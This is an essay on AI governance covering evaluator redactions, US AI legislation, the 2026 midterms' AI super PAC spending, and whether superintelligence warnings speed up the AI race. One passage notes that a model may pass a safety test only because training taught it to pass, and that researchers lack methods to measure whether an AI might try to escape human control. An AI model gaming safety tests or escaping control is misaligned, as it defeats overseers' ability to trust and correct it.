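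Employees often know more than any evaluator. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks when they report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

Companies also have their own whistleblowing policies. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by AIWI, a group that campaigns for better whistleblowing policies, calls OpenAI's January 2026 policy the most comprehensive among leading developers. AIWI and a group of experts had evaluated the previous policy and sent OpenAI their findings. Their criticism may well have prompted some of the changes, but California's law took effect the same month and also gave OpenAI a legal reason to revise the policy.

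### When scrutiny leads developers to disclose less

Letting outside evaluators in doesn't necessarily let the public see much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful in reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was able to list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

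In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its responsible scaling policy, defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would hurt Anthropic commercially and help its competitors speed up.

Race models give this defence some support. If the redacted passages explain how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research, publishing them could help rivals catch up and leave the leader less time for safety. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's profits and could spare it criticism, and readers can't tell which reason mattered most without seeing the evidence.

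Anthropic's August risk report shows what readers of a public version can miss. According to Brinsa, the public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator with access to both versions could tell the public that the case was less clear than it had seemed.

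In the early 2026 exercise at four companies, METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. By November, most of the key evidence from Anthropic was redacted. A change of subject alone could explain this, so it doesn't show that the alarm made developers more secretive. The earlier work was about whether AI agents might misbehave inside companies, while the later work was about how a company speeds up its research, which rivals would be much more interested in.

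But public attention also gives developers good reasons to say less. NPR reports that METR's findings led to calls for new regulation of AI that builds more powerful AI. Anthropic risked that reaction by letting evaluators in, while a company that kept them out would have avoided it. Consumer protection law can have a similar effect. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a developer that makes fewer specific safety promises gives the agency less to check.

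In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) explains why a trusted evaluator's verdict can't fully replace published evidence. Investors can use an audit without seeing every receipt because accountants apply settled rules, but researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. A model may also pass a safety test only because its training taught it how to pass. Evaluators therefore have to rely on judgment, which other researchers can't easily correct or turn into better standards without seeing the evidence behind it.

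Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators to check whether developers have slowed down, a task for which secrecy is less of an obstacle. An evaluator whom two rivals trust could tell each whether the other was still racing, without revealing how either trains its models. For judging danger, a stronger arrangement would give the full evidence to someone who doesn't answer to the developer and can overrule a redaction. Transluce's complete report will go to an oversight committee, but the committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's own foundation.

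## When does public concern turn into binding rules?

Anthropic can turn its evaluators away, but it has to obey the law. To get a law, concerned citizens need legislators to write and pass it, and usually a governor or president to sign it. Between 2023 and 2025, concern about AI led to hearings in Washington and disclosure laws in two states. AI became an election issue in 2026, but most of the voters who cared about it seem to have been thinking of data centres, jobs and children rather than superintelligence.

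### Why attention doesn't always lead to law

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle with five stages. At first only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that somebody can fix it. Next they realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Interest declines as people get discouraged or bored, and finally another issue replaces it. Downs thought the old issue would still get more attention than before the cycle began, and that the agencies and programmes governments created during the alarm would often survive. On this account, reformers should get something into law before the public realises how much a solution would cost.

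Downs expected this to happen to problems that hurt only a minority, have causes that benefit many people or a powerful few, and are not exciting enough to hold an audience. Superintelligence is exciting, but it has hurt nobody yet, and the work towards it produces popular products and large profits. Concern about extinction fell between 2023 and the end of 2024, as Downs would predict. It rose again in 2025, perhaps because new models and incidents can restart the cycle.

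The political scientist John Kingdon put more weight on timing. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three streams that usually develop separately: problems that people want solved, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes elections and the national mood. Major change becomes likely when all three come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. A crisis or an election can open one, but it usually closes quickly, so advocates need a proposal ready beforehand.

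Christopher Wlezien's *The Public as Thermostat* (1995) explains why demand for a policy can fall even when nobody has lost interest. In a simple version of the model,

R = P* − P,

where P* is the amount of a policy that people want, P is the amount they have, and R is how much more they ask for. Wlezien found this pattern in American attitudes to spending on defence and social programmes: when spending rose, people's appetite for more of it fell.

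Suppose people want AI rules at 70 on a scale of 100 and existing rules are at 20, so their demand for more is 50. A weak law that raised the rules to 45 would halve this demand, even though people would still want rules at 70. If more capable AI then raised the level they want to 90, demand would climb back to 45. A weak law could therefore remove much of the pressure for a strong one, unless alarm about AI increases demand faster than new laws reduce it. The model applies only if people notice what the government has done, and few voters follow AI legislation closely.

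### How often majorities get their way

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) is the best-known evidence that majorities often don't get the policies they want. They compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with the preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and organised interest groups. After accounting for the other two groups, they found that average citizens had almost no independent influence. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. A determined minority can block a bill at many points in the American system, which helps people who want to keep existing policy.

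Critics of this result point out that rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same things. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) looked at the same proposals and found that the two groups agreed on about 90% of them. When they disagreed, the rich won 53% of the time. These findings are good evidence against the claim that only the rich get their way, but weaker evidence that the public can beat an organised industry.

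For AI, Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) is probably more useful. Culpepper studied rules on corporate takeovers in several countries and found that managers usually got the rules they wanted when voters paid no attention, because politicians deferred to the managers' expertise. Business had much less of an advantage once voters paid attention to an issue. This suggests that the 86% of Americans who would require independent safety standards for AI might not get them while only a few percent of the public treat AI as a top issue.

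### From the hearings of 2023 to the laws of 2025

Sam Altman asked Congress to regulate AI in May 2023. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that more than 60 senators then attended private forums on AI, which led to a framework but no law. One recent Congress considered more than 150 AI bills and passed none. Legislators paid plenty of attention to AI, but not enough of them agreed on any one proposal.

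California came closer to binding rules with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes and keep the ability to shut a model down. The legislature passed it over opposition from much of the industry, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. Supporters could answer that new dangers are likely to appear first in the most expensive models.

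The veto came while concern about extinction was low, as Downs would expect, but Kingdon's account better explains the next year. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and in 2025 they recommended more transparency. Wiener built this into a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. In December 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Neither signature followed a surge in public alarm. The advocates had a proposal that experts had endorsed and a governor would accept, but they had to settle mostly for disclosure requirements.

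Meanwhile, the technology industry was seeking federal pre-emption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Senator Ted Cruz had championed. Well-funded lobbying can fail, but in this case it also faced organised opponents, including governors of both parties and child safety groups.

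Five months later, the industry regained some of what it had lost, without a vote. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, describe an executive order in which Trump told the administration to sue and withhold funds from states that regulate AI. The order made new state laws riskier to pass, but Sanders and Schneier overstate its effect when they say it "neutered" the states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect on schedule in January. The contrast fits Culpepper's argument, since senators had to vote on the moratorium in public, while the executive order needed only the president.

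### The bills of September 2026

The alarm of September 2026 put federal legislation back on the agenda. According to The News International, Ted Cruz joined Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune on a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that create catastrophic risks. This was a large change for Cruz, who had spent the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI.

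Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that their bill would

- permanently prohibit superintelligence
- pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules
- require federal approval before anyone deploys an advanced system
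- punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison.

Sanders argued that a system smarter than humans might act outside human control. Several employees of AI companies supported the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". The bill's ban is stricter than the conditional ban in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence.

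The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first test depends on whose ability counts and at which tasks, since AI already outdoes most people at mathematics and programming. The second is closer to what people fear, but a regulator would have to recognise the capability before the system was finished. Prosecutors would need a much clearer definition to send anyone to prison under the bill.

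Most voters in the Bryson Gillette survey opposed building superintelligence, yet the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. If it doesn't pass before the new members arrive in January 2027, it will die and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. In Kingdon's terms, the alarm supplied a problem and there were now several proposals, but favorable political conditions were still missing. The midterms, the congressional elections held halfway through a president's term, partly changed those conditions.

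### Campaign money in the midterms

Three groups of super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, made AI their cause. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, describes their backers and results:

| Network | Main backers | Aim | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Light regulation and one federal law that overrides the states | Won mostly safe seats and lost three competitive races |
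| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm | Binding rules for leading developers, with support from both parties | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Making AI industry money a liability for candidates | All of their targets lost |

By 6 November, Gage counted $27.9 million of spending on the industry's side and $44.4 million on the other. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a different tracker that put the total at $79 million across 68 seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026) gives a much larger figure, $250 million, which includes spending by the cryptocurrency industry.

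Gilens and Page's findings suggest that a popular cause would struggle against a rich industry. Here the industry was divided, and the side that wanted stronger rules spent about 60% more. Leading the Future started with around $100 million in August 2025, but Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that it received no new donations in the last full quarter before the vote. It still had more than $20 million when the campaign ended. Much of the money spent against it also came from the AI industry, and Leading the Future's backers argue that regulation protects established companies from new competitors.

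Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive November race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat whose advertisements called Graham "Data Center Darline". Democrats were winning almost everywhere, so the loss may have had little to do with AI. Public First, by comparison, backed candidates of both parties with the same aim. Its Republicans should have done better than they did if its money or its cause had been decisive.

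The other groups' record of 11 defeats from 11 targets has the same weakness. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 targets were ten different people, nine of them Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. The tenth was the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez. Gomez's defeat is harder to explain by the national swing, but one race is weak evidence.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Wiener, who wrote California's bills, won a seat in Congress.

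Such spending can influence laws without changing many votes, because politicians may avoid positions that could draw millions of dollars in attack ads. Hashim (2026), in the Transformer newsletter article *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less than they did before November.

### Did AI decide any votes?

Polls differed widely on how much AI mattered to voters. A post-election survey by the Republican firm Cygnal found that AI drove 1% of votes, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). In an October NBC News poll, 3% of voters said data centres were the country's most important issue. Yet in NBC's exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

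These results are compatible because a voter can consider several issues major but name only one as the most important. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) adds that people worry about data centres mainly because they could raise electricity prices. A voter with that worry might name the cost of living as her top issue. The article also reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, which is evidence against its headline. It suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, which left Democrats with little to distinguish them.

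Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day were "AI boosters" on its scorecard. This evidence is weaker because Newsweek did not compare them with the Republicans who won, many of whom may also have been boosters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed a new data centre in their own area but still voted mainly for Republicans. For these voters, party loyalty outweighed opposition to a local data centre.

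Local ballot measures give much clearer evidence because voters could decide about data centres without choosing a party. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily told Newsweek that Democratic and Republican areas voted in much the same way.

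*The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), which the law firm WilmerHale wrote to advise companies, agrees with Hashim's article that Congress will now pay much more attention to AI. WilmerHale calls AI a "newly prominent issue" in the campaign and discusses investigations first. It expects Democrats to question officials about chip exports, military AI and the government's model-testing centre, and to ask developers how they test and monitor their models. Hashim thinks that AI decided few votes outside some local contests, but that those votes may decide AI policy. He expects Congress to pass a strong law on the most advanced AI in the first few months of 2027.

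WilmerHale's prediction is safer, since a committee can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's agreement. Passing a law is harder and depends heavily on Trump. By WilmerHale's count, Democrats had won 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, with a few races unresolved. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need five Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take about 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted to override.

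### From "hoax" to guardrails

On 14 September 2026, the Associated Press reported that Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Two weeks later he signed the voluntary White House Accord with AI companies, and on 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Hashim and Irwin write that at its first meeting the task force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. Reuters reported that in early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. But Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

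The first moves came weeks before the election defeat, so the defeat can't explain them. Worried voters may have had some influence, since the campaign was already under way, and the companies may have too. Cappelletti notes that Trump's resistance to oversight had put him at odds with Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Opposing regulation on an industry's behalf is awkward when its leaders are asking for some. That summer's security incidents could also have persuaded officials that the danger was real.

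Trump's underlying position may have changed less than the language. The Accord and the task force are compatible with opposing binding rules, and "guardrails" can mean voluntary promises by companies. The audience on 19 November may also matter, since Trump could object to foreign or international regulation while accepting a domestic law. In Wlezien's model, a voluntary agreement could still reduce demand for a law if the public believed the government had dealt with the problem.

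Hashim, writing the morning after the election, thought the defeat made Trump more likely to sign a strong bill, because Trump hates losing and might blame the advisers who had opposed regulation, and because companies preparing for a Democratic president would resist less. Some Republicans had their own reasons to act. Spicer (2026), in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, urged the party to write the Accord into law and so win the issue by 2028. Trump's statement two weeks later is evidence against Hashim's prediction, though Trump has often changed his tone and could do so again.

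### Rules for data centres and rules for superintelligence

The voters who worried about AI mostly had more immediate problems in mind. WilmerHale lists job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots as the concerns candidates raised. People can see these harms in their own lives, or expect to soon, unlike harms from superintelligence. Concern about electricity bills may last longer than Downs's cycle would suggest because a bill arrives every month, while people get no comparable reminder of superintelligence between incidents.

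The first rules will probably concern data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Hashim quotes Goldman Sachs' warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data centre capacity. Voters who wanted cheaper electricity could therefore do more to slow AI development than any existing safety law. But a moratorium doesn't require developers to test anything, and it favours companies that already have large data centres.

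Rules to protect children would probably cover how chatbots treat young users and who pays when chatbots cause harm. Eight state attorneys general have already sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. Stronger liability would give developers a reason to be careful, but Persily thinks existing liability law would be inadequate for existential risk. He also points to testing before release and incident reporting. Even the campaigners lack a plan for jobs. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, mentioned training and possible rules on layoffs but admitted it would be hard to show which job losses AI had caused.

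Still, these concerns may help to pass rules on superintelligence. Mamo found that voters were angry less about any particular use of AI than about a world that seemed to be slipping out of their control. A legislator who wins votes by promising to stand up to AI companies has some choice in how to do it, and a bill on catastrophic risks may attract colleagues who mainly want to look tough on the industry. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, said he understood the idea of starting with children but preferred to "go big", with a federal agency that evaluates AI systems before release.

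Federal pre-emption could bring the two kinds of rules into conflict. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would override some state laws. Hashim expects a stronger bill, with tougher safety standards, mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models, and narrower pre-emption. Developers might accept federal tests for catastrophic risk in return for fewer state rules. But if that deal also cancelled state protections for children or workers, it would replace rules many voters wanted with safeguards few had asked for.

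## Can warnings about superintelligence speed up the race?

Campaigners who want laws on superintelligence have to persuade people that it would be extraordinarily powerful and could arrive soon. But an investor or defence official who believes them may decide to build it first. Several leading developers already exist partly because their founders feared superintelligence. It is hard to tell how much the warnings sped up the race, because AI was also becoming a very good investment.

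### Attention hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues the ways true information can cause harm. Some details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can also be dangerous without the details, because showing that something is possible can encourage others to repeat it. Even when a powerful idea is already public, drawing attention to it can lead others to pursue it, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. For example, an enemy has countless methods of attack to choose from, and if a country's experts talk constantly about defending against viral attacks, they draw the enemy's attention to that method.

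Secrecy can have the same effect. An adversary who discovers that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He hopes that research into existential risks does more good than harm, but he doesn't try to test this.

AI differs from these examples because a worried person who starts an AI company may think she is preventing harm, while a terrorist who chooses a virus knows he is causing it. She has heard warnings that superintelligence is near and would be powerful and dangerous. If she thinks the danger depends mainly on who builds it, those warnings give her a reason to compete.

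Warnings can also make a subject respectable. Bostrom observes that serious academics may avoid topics that attract crackpots, to protect their reputations. Human-level AI was such a topic around 2010, so interest from famous people probably made it easier to work on openly.

### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and considered AI the greatest risk of the century. He and Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, had helped to start. Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, invested in the company. Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, says most people then regarded AI as a dead end (interview summarised in Shortform, 2026).

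The warnings may have mattered more for DeepMind than in any later case, because few other investors were interested. The prospect of profit also helps explain the investment, since venture capitalists make their largest returns on improbable bets, but it doesn't explain how the founders and their investor met. Without that meeting, DeepMind might have started later or stayed small. However, Google already had a deep-learning group by 2011, and a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012 convinced many companies that neural networks would be profitable, so large investments in AI would almost certainly have followed anyway.

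Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which alarmed Elon Musk. In a 2026 trial over OpenAI's nonprofit status, Musk traced OpenAI's origin to a quarrel in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" (Fortune, 2026). Musk wanted a "counterpoint" to Google, which he said had all the money, computers and talent (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*).

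Sam Altman had publicly called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In May 2015 he told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first", as quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. A month later he suggested delaying a public letter on regulation until their laboratory was under way, and Musk replied, "Agree on all." Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces the exchange. Their fear of AI therefore led them to start a competitor to Google before they asked for regulation.

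A worried newcomer doesn't necessarily make things safer, even if she is more careful than the leader. Suppose the leader's AI would be safe with probability r and the newcomer's with probability s. The newcomer has a chance w of winning, and the extra competition lowers everyone's safety by d. Her entry helps only if

w(s − r) > d.

If a founder is 30 percentage points safer than her rivals and has a 20% chance of winning, her entry adds 6 points of safety. But if the extra competition reduces safety by 10 points, her entry causes a net loss of 4. Founders tend to overrate their own care and their chances of winning, so some will enter when they would do more good by staying out.

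Profit doesn't explain OpenAI's founding well, since it began as a nonprofit. Musk testified that he deliberately chose this structure for the public good, but in a November 2015 email that OpenAI has published, he suggested that an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. Profit is a much stronger explanation for the company's growth. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI (2024). Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise what the company needed. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

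Robertson (2026) reports that Musk also testified he would have created something like OpenAI on his own. That suggests he didn't need Altman, but the warnings still influenced him, because his stated motive was fear. Without that fear, Google would still have developed AI and another company might have released a popular chatbot, but until then Google would probably have had less reason to hurry.

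Concern about AI led to another new company in 2021, when researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic. Many of them would presumably have kept building AI at OpenAI otherwise, so their departure may have added a competitor without adding many researchers. In the 2013 race model, extra teams usually make a disaster more likely, though Anthropic's influence on its rivals' safety practices may have offset some of that risk.

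### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

In a February 2023 post reproduced by the newsletter Smoking Robot, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman is a good witness to why OpenAI started, because he was there. His claim that Yudkowsky did "more than anyone else" is less convincing, because it would put Yudkowsky ahead of the people who invented the methods and designed the chips. Altman also had a motive for saying it, since Yudkowsky had been accusing developers like him of endangering humanity.

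Even if Altman was right, warnings don't account for all of Yudkowsky's influence. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build superintelligence, and only later made its dangers his main subject. Some of the people he influenced may have responded to his early enthusiasm.

### The 2023 pause letter and xAI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it. In July he announced a new AI company, xAI, and by November it was offering a ChatGPT rival called Grok. Fortune (2023) noted both Grok and his long record of warnings about AI.

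Musk registered xAI in Nevada about two weeks before the letter came out, so the letter didn't cause him to start the company. ChatGPT is a better explanation, since it had attracted an enormous audience within months and shown investors what a chatbot could be worth. A six-month pause would also have helped a newcomer catch up, which gave Musk a selfish reason to sign, whether or not he also had a sincere one. At the 2026 trial, the judge remarked that Musk, despite the risks he described, was "creating a company that is in the exact same space".

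No leading developer paused after the letter, and it is hard to name one that started because of it. Musk's behaviour suggests that fear of superintelligence doesn't stop a person from trying to build it, but it is weaker evidence that public warnings lead others to try.

### How talk of a race can create one

Some people who warn about the dangers of AI also name a rival. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the risks of an actual AI race from the risks of describing AI development as a race. The description alone could make cooperation harder and encourage developers to cut corners. They accept that talk of a race also reflected real changes, such as China's announcement of ambitious goals for AI.

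Talk of an AI race can help start one. A government hears that its rival is racing and spends more on AI. The rival notices and does the same, which seems to confirm the original claim. The imagined missile gap of the late 1950s had a similar effect. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that countries need to trust each other before they can hold back, and each speech about winning reduces that trust.

People who want public money have a reason to give such warnings. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) argues that an us-versus-them account of AI wins government support but also gives China a reason to race. Transformer reports that in 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

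In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner both warned about superintelligence and argued for winning the race to build it. He predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI, wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy. He then started an investment fund that bets mainly on energy, chips and data centres. By spring 2026 it reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion.

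In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The essay had circulated widely by then, but there is no evidence that it caused the recommendation, and the commission had long been concerned about Chinese technology. Congress did not create the programme. A year later, Trump also compared the Genesis Mission, a government effort to use AI in science, to the Manhattan Project.

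Talk of an AI race was routine by 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) quotes Trump as saying that the United States needs stronger AI than any other country and is racing for global dominance. That spring, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another nation set the global standard. According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei agreed with Bessent in September that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger. Amodei argued that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects.

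Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what a "lead" means. A country can have the best models but lag in robots, factories or electricity. He also warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the companies' work before the advantage became permanent.

Warnings about superintelligence seem to have helped turn its development into a contest between the US and China. Transformer reports that the Biden administration restricted chip exports to China in 2022 partly because of the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance. One of the officials involved, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded. But the controls were meant to slow China, and a larger lead can give a developer more time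 for safety.

Under Trump, talk of a race has depended much less on belief in superintelligence. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and his colleague David Sacks defined winning as having the world run on American technology. Companies also invoke the race in ordinary lobbying. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning Californians that SB 1047 would let China take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the wider pattern the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which everyone endorses responsible AI while the race gives them a reason to defer or weaken actual limits.

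The Transformer article also expresses doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI, and its latest five-year plan says only that the country will explore ways to develop it. However, the heads of several Chinese companies want to build AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the article, so the article isn't independent support for his 2018 argument.

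### What the experiments found

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested messages about a race in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They told every participant that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some participants then read one of these articles:

- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a national security official.
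- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Musk.
- An arms race could increase that risk, with Stephen Hawking's appeal to use AI for the good of all people.

Only the Musk article had a clear effect. It caused a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. Its readers were also more likely to see a conflict between such investment and cooperation with China, while many other participants saw none. The nationalist article changed little, so race rhetoric may sway the public less than its critics fear. But the control group had also read that a race was beginning, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of that claim alone.

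Warnings about AI in general can reduce support for developing it, though a single sentence does little and longer texts do more. Bingaman and colleagues (2021) found 55% support among people who read that AI could "spell the end of humanity" and 58% among people who read no message. In May 2024, Americans who read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's risks became clearly less supportive of developing it, and their support for federal regulation rose by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. An article of the same length on AI's benefits increased support for AI but didn't reduce support for regulation.

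Warnings about superintelligence also seem to affect newcomers most. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote with Yudkowsky. Among those who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. The audience had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group.

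Focus groups in July and August 2026 suggest that the choice of evidence affects how persuasive warnings are. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. When the researchers replaced those warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack, both groups found catastrophic risks more plausible. The researchers also changed other parts of the script, so the attack may not explain the whole difference. Some conservative men worried that China wouldn't restrain itself if the United States did, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

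However, learning about AI might make people want the benefits of leading in it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that people who were more familiar with AI considered US leadership more important, even after accounting for age, sex and education, but were no more worried about China leading. People who already valued technology may simply have learned more about AI. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority of voters asked to choose in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

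*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examines a choice closer to a developer's own. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid unsafe option that built up a risk to themselves, which could reach 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Their unsafe choices reflected their attitude to risk, early momentum, their opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. A warning that a rival is ahead could therefore undo some of the caution that a warning about danger creates.

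None of these studies can measure the attention hazard directly. One rich founder or determined government is enough to start a new project, and a survey of ordinary citizens could easily miss such a rare response.

### Who still needs to hear the warning?

Supporters of public warnings reply that developers and states already know what is at stake, so more publicity mainly informs people who could restrain them. This argument is much stronger now than in 2010, because anyone with enough money to compete has heard of AGI, while most people in the Engagious focus groups had never heard of the Hugging Face attack. *Against racing to AGI* adds that cooperation becomes realistic once the leading countries understand the risks of a race. On this view, silence would let the race continue and deprive governments of a reason to end it.

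One objection is that an attention hazard doesn't require anyone to learn something new. An official may have known about superintelligence for years without making it a priority. If a warning convinces him that it is near but not that it would be hard to control, he may push for a national project to build it.

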